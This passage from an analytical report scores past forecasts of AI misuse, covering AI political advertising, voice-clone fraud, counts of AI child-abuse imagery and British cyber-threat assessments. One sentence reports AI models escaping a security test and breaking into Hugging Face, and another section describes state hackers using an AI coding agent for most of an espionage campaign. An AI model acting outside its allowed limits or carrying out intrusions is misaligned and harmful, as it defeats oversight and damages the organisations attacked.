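Two years later, American campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. By early September 2026, it had identified at least 164 such advertisements for the new elections (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By 11 October, campaigns had spent more than $137 million on 220 videos (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts final spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total.

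More than 70 per cent of the 220 videos had no disclosure that AI was used. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame laws that vary from state to state. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that campaigns have not always complied even in states with disclosure laws.

These figures count any video made even partly with AI, including an advertisement whose only synthetic element is a stock shot of two people shaking hands, so they do not measure deception. At the other extreme, the Texas Republican Ken Paxton ran an advertisement that showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender. The crayon might warn viewers that the scene was a parody, but the monologue attributed invented words to a real candidate. Anyone checking a prediction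 about deceptive fakes would first have to sort the 220 videos by content.

The midterms also show how much willingness to use AI video matters. Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81 per cent of the videos and accounted for 88 per cent of the spending to mid-October. Democrats could buy the same software but largely avoided fabricated attack videos, hoping voters would punish their opponents for using them, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns had been slow to adopt AI video because they worried about ethics and their supporters' reactions. He thinks Republicans moved first because their voters were less hostile to the technology. AI video also improved between the two elections, so the increase was not due to changing attitudes alone.

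Much of the AI material in 2026 came from campaigns and political groups that advertised under their own names, while the early warnings had mostly been about anonymous manipulators and foreign governments.

Foreign governments also continued to use AI, usually as one tool among several. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had closed accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of the resulting stories spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen publications, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted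 little notice. In both campaigns, the parts that reached an audience depended on old-fashioned deception, such as front organisations and false bylines.

### Did the fakes change anyone's vote?

The number of fakes and the money spent on them measure how often people use AI, not whether it works. Brundage and colleagues kept these questions separate in 2018, writing that it was unclear how far automated political accounts succeeded in shaping public opinion. Many later warnings treated the prediction that there would be many fakes and the prediction that fakes would change an election's result as the same.

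Some researchers think they can measure the effect by showing political material to randomly chosen people and comparing their views with those of people who didn't see it. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The version that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This shows that AI can persuade people, but the participants had agreed to talk to a machine, and a voter who scrolls past a fake video gives it far less attention.

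Experiments on ordinary campaigning suggest that most fakes would have little effect on voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. A fake advertisement probably wouldn't be much more persuasive than a genuine one unless it contained a damaging claim that people believed.

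Sceptics reply that nobody can rerun an election without the fakes. Researchers rarely know who saw a video, particularly if people shared it in private messages. The effect may also be too small to detect. If a fake persuaded 0.5 per cent of all voters to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point, which could decide a close race. Yet an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

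Other effects might not show up in the vote. Ridout worries that candidates will spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of explaining their policies, that people may absorb a false claim even when they know the video is artificial, and that some voters will stop believing anything. Surveys could track these changes over several years, but it would be hard to separate AI's influence from other reasons for distrust.

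The sceptics are right about single elections, so a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there was none. But by the same argument, nobody could confirm a prediction that fakes will swing an election. Forecasters would do better to predict something observable, such as the share of voters who believe a particular false claim a week after it appears. On the evidence so far, political fakes did become common, though later than predicted, and the predicted electoral crisis did not happen in 2024.

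### Cloned voices and faces in fraud

Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to imitate people with synthetic speech, and an apparent case came a year later. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call in which he thought he recognised his German boss's voice. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI. The prediction probably came true, but the evidence is imperfect because nobody recovered the software.

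"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) also suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pass as another person in a video chat. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with faked versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million). This is the best-known case of the warnings coming true, although police believed the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public recordings. No chatbot was holding a conversation, so the case falls short of what the 2018 paper described. It fits University College London's 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes better, which put audio and video impersonation at the top.

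A single theft cannot show how common such frauds are. The best official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts public complaints about internet crime.

| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Reported losses | Share of AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | 71% |
| Fraudulent business emails and calls | $30 million | 3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud, including fake relatives in distress | $19 million | 2% |
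| All AI-related complaints (22,364) | $893 million | 100% |

Victims lost just over $5 million to fake calls from a relative in trouble, the use of voice cloning that worries many families. Far more money went to bogus investments, in which fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once or to make videos of celebrities recommending a scheme. The forecasters had identified the right technology but focused less on the kind of fraud that would make the most money from it.

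People filed about a million complaints of all kinds in 2025 and reported losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AI-related complaints therefore made up about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. Investment frauds cause large losses with or without AI, so the difference does not mean that AI doubles a fraudster's takings.

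The real share could be higher or lower. Victims reported $632 million in AI-related investment losses, out of more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and the FBI infers from this gap that many victims miss AI's role. But the gap would also exist if most of those frauds did not involve AI. Some complaints may also mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a worthless "AI trading" program.

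The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including losses that victims never reported, and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). These are reasonable guesses at the scale of the problem. But because both figures are about seven times the reported losses, they add no separate evidence about AI's share, which remains about 4 per cent.

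In a much-quoted 2024 forecast, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Steady growth at that pace would give about $22 billion in 2025, close to the FBI's total for all internet crime. The forecast therefore looks good if it is about total losses, but poor so far if it is about losses from AI, because victims connected less than $1 billion of their losses with AI.

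British officials made a more modest prediction in October 2023. They thought it highly likely that criminals' use of generative AI would make scams, voice cloning and other crimes more frequent and more sophisticated by 2025. If "highly likely" is taken as 85 per cent, the squared error is 0.02 if the prediction was right and 0.72 if it was wrong. It was right if it means only that more criminals used AI to deceive people. If it means that AI caused a rise in fraud as a whole, the complaint figures cannot show whether it was right. It is also unproven that AI makes each attempt at fraud more likely to succeed, because there is no count of attempts.

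### Sexual abuse images

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted face-swapped pornography on Reddit in late 2017. Reddit closed the forum devoted to it in February 2018, about two weeks before Brundage and colleagues published their survey. Their scenarios include five about manipulating what the public sees and believes, but none about sexual images. This omission is partly excusable because they held their workshop a year earlier, before the Reddit posts. The experts who met at University College London in 2019 did not have that excuse. They ranked 20 crimes, including fake reviews and burglary by small robots, but not the making of sexual fakes.

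Evidence of what people wanted was available before the London ranking came out. In September 2019, *The State of Deepfakes*, by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at the detection company Deeptrace, reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96 per cent were pornography made without the subject's consent. These videos depicted many actresses and singers and had more than 100 million views.

By October 2023 the British government had put AI-generated child sexual abuse images on the same list as scams and voice cloning. This prediction took less foresight, because analysts could already see the problem. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and works to get them removed, had been monitoring AI versions since early that year, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The officials correctly predicted that there would be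 more, and their 85 per cent again gives a squared error of only 0.02.

The table gives the charity's counts of AI-generated child abuse material. IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that it found 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from that percentage. The video counts come from IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026), and the later image counts come from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

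| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,440 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | No figure in this count |

The growth has been uneven. The number of still images analysts found fell in 2025, while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. In six months of 2026, they found more still images than in all of 2025. The 2026 figure excludes videos, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes, so the total for those six months was probably higher. Almost two-thirds of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category, and many showed real, recognisable children.

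These numbers cover only the material that analysts found and assessed, so they don't measure how much offenders made. One large collection can add thousands of images, and a decision to search a new forum can change the trend. It is also hard to calculate what share of all child abuse material is made with AI. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of such material of all kinds in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), but one report can lead to a single picture or a whole website. Unlike with fraud, AI's part in the crime doesn't have to be inferred, because the image itself is the product of the AI.

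The charity's staff have also read conversations in which offenders compete to produce more realistic and more extreme scenes, which is unusually direct evidence of intent. On capability, IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that analysts used to recognise many synthetic images by their "overly polished look", but found in 2025 that this no longer worked.

Fake nudes of acquaintances are harder to count. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Many children never report such images, and others may not know they exist. The Grok episode better shows the potential scale. The Center for Countering Digital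 Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. That estimate includes images of people in swimwear, so it is not a count of fake nudes.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI apps that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Would an assessment of intent have done better?

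A forecaster in late 2019 who asked what people were already using fakes for would have ranked sexual abuse first. Public evidence pointed heavily to that use, and easier tools were likely to attract people who only weakly wanted such images. An assessment of intent would clearly have predicted this better than the two early surveys did.

Capability and intent assessment would have been less help in ranking fraud. Criminals already had methods that worked, such as emails, scripts and cheap human callers. To predict that AI would account for a small share of losses at first, a forecaster would also have needed to estimate uplift, or how much AI would improve on those methods. Without that estimate, the large number of criminals who wanted other people's money might have suggested that fraud would be the biggest use.

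In politics, an analyst who looked only at intent could easily have joined the alarmed experts in wrongly predicting a wave of fakes in 2024. Russia had interfered in the 2016 American election, and many governments and parties plainly wanted to influence voters. To get 2024 right, the analyst would have had to notice that propagandists could already take a real clip out of context for free, and that candidates feared a scandal if voters caught them using a fake of a rival. The same analyst might then have assumed that candidates would stay cautious in 2026, and missed the surge in AI advertisements.

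The comparison does not isolate intent as neatly as it first appears to, because the three uses demand different things of a fake.

| Use | What the fake has to achieve | Main alternative without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political deception | Survive checks by journalists and opponents, or work as open mockery | Real clips out of context, ordinary lies |
| Fraud | Convince one person until the money has gone | Emails, scripts, human callers |
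| Sexual abuse | Humiliate or gratify, even if everyone knows it is fake | Slow editing by hand |

The crude tools of 2018 were good enough to humiliate people sexually but rarely to fool journalists, so sexual fakes might have come first even if equal numbers of people had wanted each of the three kinds. Safeguards also differed, because large AI companies tried to stop users from making pictures of candidates, while many makers of abuse images ran models on their own computers, where no company could block them.

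Hindsight makes the case for intent look stronger in other ways. Nobody published an intent-based ranking in 2018 or 2019 that could now be scored, so the comparison is between real forecasts and an imaginary one made with knowledge of which evidence mattered. The most useful evidence, the Deeptrace count, recorded observed use, and a forecaster could have extended that trend without thinking about motives. Deeptrace also counted only videos, which favoured the use that depended on them most. A 2019 count of misleading text or fraudulent phone calls would have pointed to other uses.

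The early experts may also have been ranking dangers by potential damage rather than likelihood. A stolen national election would do enormous damage, so they had reason to discuss it even if it was unlikely. That could justify ranking political fakes high, but it does not explain leaving out sexual fakes, which were already harming people when the London group met.

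## Which predictions about AI-assisted hacking came true?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, has published forecasts of AI-assisted hacking since January 2024. Unusually for an intelligence agency, it includes probabilities. Most of its forecasts with a clear outcome were right, though several were easy. Its worst mistake was to assume attackers would need good training data and AI expertise of their own for advanced uses. By September 2025, a state-backed group was using a commercial model for most of the work in a spying campaign. The agency judged attackers' aims fairly well but underestimated how fast AI would improve.

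### The January 2024 assessment

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. It sorted attackers into three groups, rated each group's intent and capability, and estimated how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack.

| | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
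|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | High | High | Opportunistic |
| Capability | Highly skilled in AI and hacking, well resourced | Skilled in hacking, some limits on resources | Novice skills, limited resources |
| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malicious software and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
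| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On the agency's scale, "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift". The analysts therefore expected AI to help novices most with deceiving people, and to help nobody much with moving between computers on a network.

Separate columns are better than treating all hackers as one actor, but the intent row adds little. States and organised criminals both rate "high", although states may want secrets and criminals money. "Opportunistic" describes how people choose their targets, not how much they want to attack them. The malicious software row is also hard to score. The analysts rated the uplift higher for novices than for organised criminals, but wrote in the text that any such uplift was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable.

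The analysts' most important judgements were that advanced uses of AI were highly likely to be limited to attackers with quality training data, resources, and expertise in both AI and hacking, and that "more advanced uses" were "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

They based all of this on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which they defined as an advanced system with a transformative effect on society. They advised readers to keep the assumption under review, because a breakthrough could change the threat considerably. Stating the assumption was good practice, but they did not say how likely it was to fail.

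### The May 2025 assessment

The agency's next assessment covered the period to 2027. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to the trade news site Tech Monitor, so the public saw something close to what officials read.

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people. Sixteen months later, the agency thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It also judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

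That forecast is the most testable in the document, but it is not among the six key judgements at the front. Five of the six contain the phrase "almost certainly", and none predicts a countable event. The analysts also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier. The company had high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few.

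Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it. The AI sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account. The company's own estimate of 80 to 90 per cent measures the share of the work rather than its difficulty, so the remaining 10 to 20 per cent may have included the decisions that success depended on. Still, Anthropic worked from records of what the hackers had asked its model to do.

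In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The company thought one person with AI had done what would previously have taken a team.

### What attackers did in 2026

The cases Google reported in 2026 went further. Criminals used AI to exploit a previously unknown software weakness, North Korean hackers automated their study of known ones, and by September a credential thief's system was fixing its own problems without an operator. Anthropic's September 2026 report described more cases of successful data theft.

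It is less clear that Britain suffered more serious attacks as a result. The table shows the agency's figures for each year to the end of August. The 2025 figures appear in HSToday and the 2026 figures in Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Earlier figures come from the agency's reviews of those years.

| Year to August | Reports of attacks | Incidents needing the agency's support | Nationally significant incidents |
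|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Nationally significant incidents more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, then fell by 61 per cent in the year when AI was most capable and most widely used. The fall might be due to chance, better defences or a change in how officials classify incidents. The figures don't show how many attackers used AI.

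Most successful attacks in 2026 used familiar methods. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that even hackers linked to governments often got in through weaknesses the victim could already have fixed. An attacker may gain little from better methods if the old ones still work.

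### Five judgements scored

A scorer can read "unlikely" as 30 per cent and "highly likely" as 85 per cent, the midpoints of their ranges on the British yardstick. The squared error for "unlikely" is then (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.30² = 0.09 if it does not. For "highly likely", it is 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.7225 if it does not.

The judgement that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 appears to have been right, which gives it a squared error of 0.09. The analysts never defined "advanced", but they gave generating advanced malware as an example. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the hackers it had caught had made no meaningful breakthrough in creating new malware, and Google reached a similar conclusion about users of its Gemini model in January 2025. A government could have made such a breakthrough in secret. If the analysts had written "before 2026",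 the spying campaign would probably have counted against them, and the error would have been 0.49.

The judgement about who could make advanced use of AI did worse. The analysts judged that, until January 2026, attackers would need training data, expertise and resources to do so. The Chinese group probably had plenty of money and hacking skill, but it used a commercial model, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it needed training data of its own. The extortionist apparently had no large organisation. If the analysts meant that attackers had to meet all three conditions, the judgement was wrong and gets a penalty of 0.7225. If they meant only that advanced uses would stay mostly with skilled attackers, it was roughly right and gets a penalty of 0.0225. The first reading is closer to the text, because they also wrote that training AI on quality data would "remain crucial".

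In May 2025 the agency thought it highly likely that, by 2027, skilled attackers would be using AI-enabled automation to avoid detection and attack on a larger scale. There is good evidence of attacks on a larger scale, since the Chinese group pursued about thirty targets and the North Koreans automated thousands of requests. There is less evidence that automation helped attackers avoid detection. If the judgement is counted as right, its error is 0.0225.

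The agency also thought it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit unknown weaknesses if they could adapt or build their own models. The criminals Google described in May 2026 used AI for this, so this forecast also scores 0.0225. A strict scorer might want proof that they had adapted a model rather than used one unmodified.

The forecast about fully automated attacks is not yet due. "To 2027" could mean until the year begins or until it ends. The 2025 spying campaign was not fully automated, because people made the main decisions. The credential thief whom Google described in September 2026 came closer, but it is debatable whether that attack was "advanced".

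In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in looks both advanced and automated, but no attacker had ordered it. The agency wrote about the "development" of such attacks without saying that a hostile person had to be behind them. However, its next sentence, about skilled attackers needing to stay involved, suggests that it meant deliberate attacks. If so, the forecast had not been proved wrong as of early December 2026.

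| Judgement | Read as | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced uses before 2025 | 30% | Apparently did not happen | 0.09 |
| Advanced uses restricted to attackers with data, expertise and resources | 85% | Depends on the reading | 0.02 or 0.72 |
| Skilled attackers automate with AI by 2027 | 85% | Happened | 0.02 |
| AI improves attacks through unknown weaknesses | 85% | Happened | 0.02 |
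| Fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 | 30% | Not yet due | 0.09 or 0.49 |

The average score depends on how the wording is interpreted in the two doubtful rows. If both are given the more favourable result, the average is 0.05, better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074. If both are given the less favourable result, it is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always saying 50 per cent.

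The two clear successes from 2025 also required little foresight, because the agency was mostly predicting that existing activity would continue. In the same document, it wrote that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to find weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them.

### Judgements that nobody can score

The lead judgement of the January 2024 assessment was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Later that year, NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase both. An NCSC press release made the same claim and mentioned the January assessment. Neither included a count of attacks that used AI.

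The incident figures can be used to argue for or against the judgement, because reports of attacks fell over the forecast period while nationally significant incidents rose. Checking the judgement properly would also require estimating how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The analysts did suggest a test, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This test is weak because attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a new criminal gang or a serious flaw in a widely used program. By the same reasoning, the fall in serious incidents in 2026 would suggest that attackers had stopped benefiting from AI, but evidence from Google and Anthropic contradicts that.

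Several judgements from May 2025 have similar problems. The agency thought there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that did not. Well-defended and badly defended systems have always existed side by side, so it is hard to imagine what would prove this wrong. The agency also judged that "technical surprise is likely", but did not say what would count as a surprise, or to whom.

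At the other extreme, the agency saw a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. If "remote" is read as 2.5 per cent and this does not happen, the error is 0.0006. Almost anyone would have made the same judgement, yet adding a dozen like it to the table would make the agency's average error look very small.

"Realistic possibility" has the opposite weakness, because a forecast in those terms scores about the same whether or not the event happens. The agency used the phrase to forecast that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged. At 45 per cent, the squared error is 0.30 if the event happens and 0.20 if it does not.

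In 2025 the agency wrote that the time between the disclosure of a weakness and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Researchers could score this forecast with more data if they measured the interval the same way before and after it was made, but a shorter interval would not prove that AI was the cause.

### Why five scores cannot show calibration

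If the agency is perfectly calibrated, 30 per cent of the events it calls unlikely will happen. For two independent "unlikely" judgements, there is a 49 per cent chance that neither event happens, a 42 per cent chance that one does and a 9 per cent chance that both do. None of these results would be good evidence of poor calibration.

The "highly likely" judgements are no more informative. If an agency's "highly likely" events happen 85 per cent of the time, it would get three out of three right 61 per cent of the time, but an overconfident agency whose events happen only 60 per cent of the time would still do so 22 per cent of the time. Measuring the true rate to within about 10 percentage points would take around 50 such judgements.

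Even 50 forecasts might not be enough if they all concerned the same technology. A sudden improvement in AI could make several events happen at once, just as one recession can spoil many economic forecasts. Mandel and Barnes could assess the Canadian analysts much more reliably because they had 1,514 forecasts about many countries and subjects.

### The joint warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint statement titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

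The sentence is almost impossible to score because it gives no probability and "months" could mean three or thirty. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies were trying to persuade company directors to act, so they may have cared more about urgency than precision. They advised installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting who has access to what, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

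They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". This warning also applies to the British forecasts, which look about two years ahead.

By November, companies were finding more weaknesses in their software. Martin reports that some were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The number of weaknesses found is an ambiguous measure of danger, because once a company repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against customers who install the update.

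### The forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the series to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, contains several forecasts for the same period.

The most specific prediction is that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Ransomware attacks on this infrastructure are already common. In 2024, for example, one on Synnovis, a company that supplies the National Health Service, seriously disrupted patients' care. The uncertain part is therefore whether the malware will be "AI-powered", and whether investigators will be able to tell.

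If "AI-powered malware" includes anything criminals wrote with a chatbot's help, it may already have appeared without anyone noticing. Malware that consults an AI model while it runs is rarer and easier to recognise. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, but this turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The discovery showed that such misuse was possible but was not evidence that a criminal had tried it.

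"By 2028" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means by the end of 2027, but The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) extends the period to about November 2028.

The press release and news coverage also changed the stated probability. The headline of the agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and omits both "highly likely" and ransomware. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) presents the event as certain in the headline but only "likely" in the summary underneath. On the yardstick, a "highly likely" event has a 10% to 20% chance of not happening.

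The annual review also calls it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by 2028. It doesn't define "routinely", so the prediction could already be true. The agency wrote in January 2024 that every type of attacker was using AI to some degree, and Google now assumes that every attacker it tracks is doing so.

Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, made a more cautious forecast in June 2026. He said that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in outdated technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. "Likely" means only about a 55 to 75 per cent chance. A scorer could test this by counting the organisations attacked through old, unsupported systems, but would need to decide beforehand how many count as "a large scale".

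In November Horne also spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick. It resembles "realistic possibility", which means a little under 50 per cent, but many listeners would assume a higher probability. One fair test would be whether the agency records more than 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2027.

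Defenders may prevent some of what the agency predicts. Martin reports that the British government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The agency thinks defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they control their own systems, but only if they invest in using it. It did not give separate probabilities for an attack with and without these defences, so if few attacks occur in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the prediction was wrong or the defences worked.

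### China's intent

Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure. This statement assesses both intent and capability, and the evidence for intent differs from the evidence for capability.

There is plenty of evidence of capability. In April 2026 Horne described an "eye-watering level of sophistication" in the operations of China's intelligence and military agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. The 2025 spying campaign suggests that Chinese state hackers can also use AI.

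Intent is harder to establish. In February 2024 the British agency co-signed a warning that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis or war. These preparations are better evidence of intent than a speech, because they took a lot of work and China tried to hide them. But a government can want the ability to cut off a rival's electricity during a war without wanting to use it now. The Straits Times notes that Beijing, like Moscow and Tehran, has repeatedly denied similar accusations. The denials are weak evidence either way, because any government would make them.

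No ordinary outcome could prove the judgement about intent wrong. An attack would support it, but the absence of one wouldn't refute it, because China may have been deterred or may be waiting. The agency could have made the judgement more testable by predicting behaviour, such as whether investigators would find Chinese hackers inside British power or water companies by a given date.

Russia has shown its intent more openly. Britain and the European Union blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives the total for all hostile states from January to May 2026. These cases show that some governments are willing to attack infrastructure, but not that they needed AI to do it.

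### Capability, intent or pace?

The agency made few obvious errors about intent. It correctly expected spies to keep spying and criminals to keep stealing. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) still describes AI as unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. But the agency's ratings were so broad that they could hardly have been wrong. It also seems to have wrongly assumed that the most capable states would build or train their own systems, a choice that depends on both intent and capability. The Chinese group instead used an American company's product, even though this exposed its work to that company.

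The capability errors were more serious. The agency overrated the importance of training data. It also expected AI to provide minimal uplift in moving through a victim's network, but by September 2025 an AI model was doing some of that work for the Chinese hackers. This suggests that the group saved considerable labour, though it doesn't prove that they became better at the task, since skilled people could have done the same job.

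Both mistaken predictions were reasonable for the AI available in January 2024. Models then could answer questions and write short programs, but they could not reliably carry out long tasks on their own. Claude Code did not exist until the following year. Hackers in Meta's 2024 trial gained no significant advantage from the company's model, while penetration testers in the 2026 trial gained a large advantage from AI. The agency judged the models of the time fairly accurately, and its main error was underestimating how quickly better ones would replace them.

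The forecast assumed there would be no breakthrough in AI. But AI improved in many steps, and nobody could point to one day on which it became "transformative", so it was never clear when readers should stop relying on the forecast.

Forecasts would have been more useful if they had stated a probability for fast AI progress. Suppose a forecaster in January 2024 thought that an AI-run spying campaign by the end of 2025 had an 80 per cent chance if AI improved quickly and a 5 per cent chance if it did not. With a 10 per cent chance of rapid improvement, the overall probability is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 12.5 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, it is 42.5 per cent, even though the forecaster's view of hackers is the same.

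Britain's AI Security Institute has since seen the same trend. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes AI agents as "making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios". In December 2026, a month after its forecasts to 2028, the NCSC published a statement by Peter Haigh titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The title is about what AI can do, so it does not by itself imply that attackers' aims have changed or that attacks have become more frequent.

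The agency underestimated how fast AI capability would grow, but it did not underestimate harm by as much. Britain had fewer nationally significant incidents in 2026 than in 2025. This may be partly because many organisations were already so easy to break into that attackers didn't need better tools. If companies fix those old weaknesses, attackers will have more reason to use AI's new capabilities.

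## What does the record show about AI and mass-casualty attacks?

There is no public evidence that anyone has killed large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon made using AI. Several attackers consulted chatbots before bombings or shootings, but nothing published shows that they needed the help. Meanwhile, AI's ability to help with dangerous biology grew faster than most specialists expected. Because there have been so few attacks, the record is a better test of forecasts about what AI can do than of forecasts about how often people will use it to kill.

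### Warnings from companies and governments

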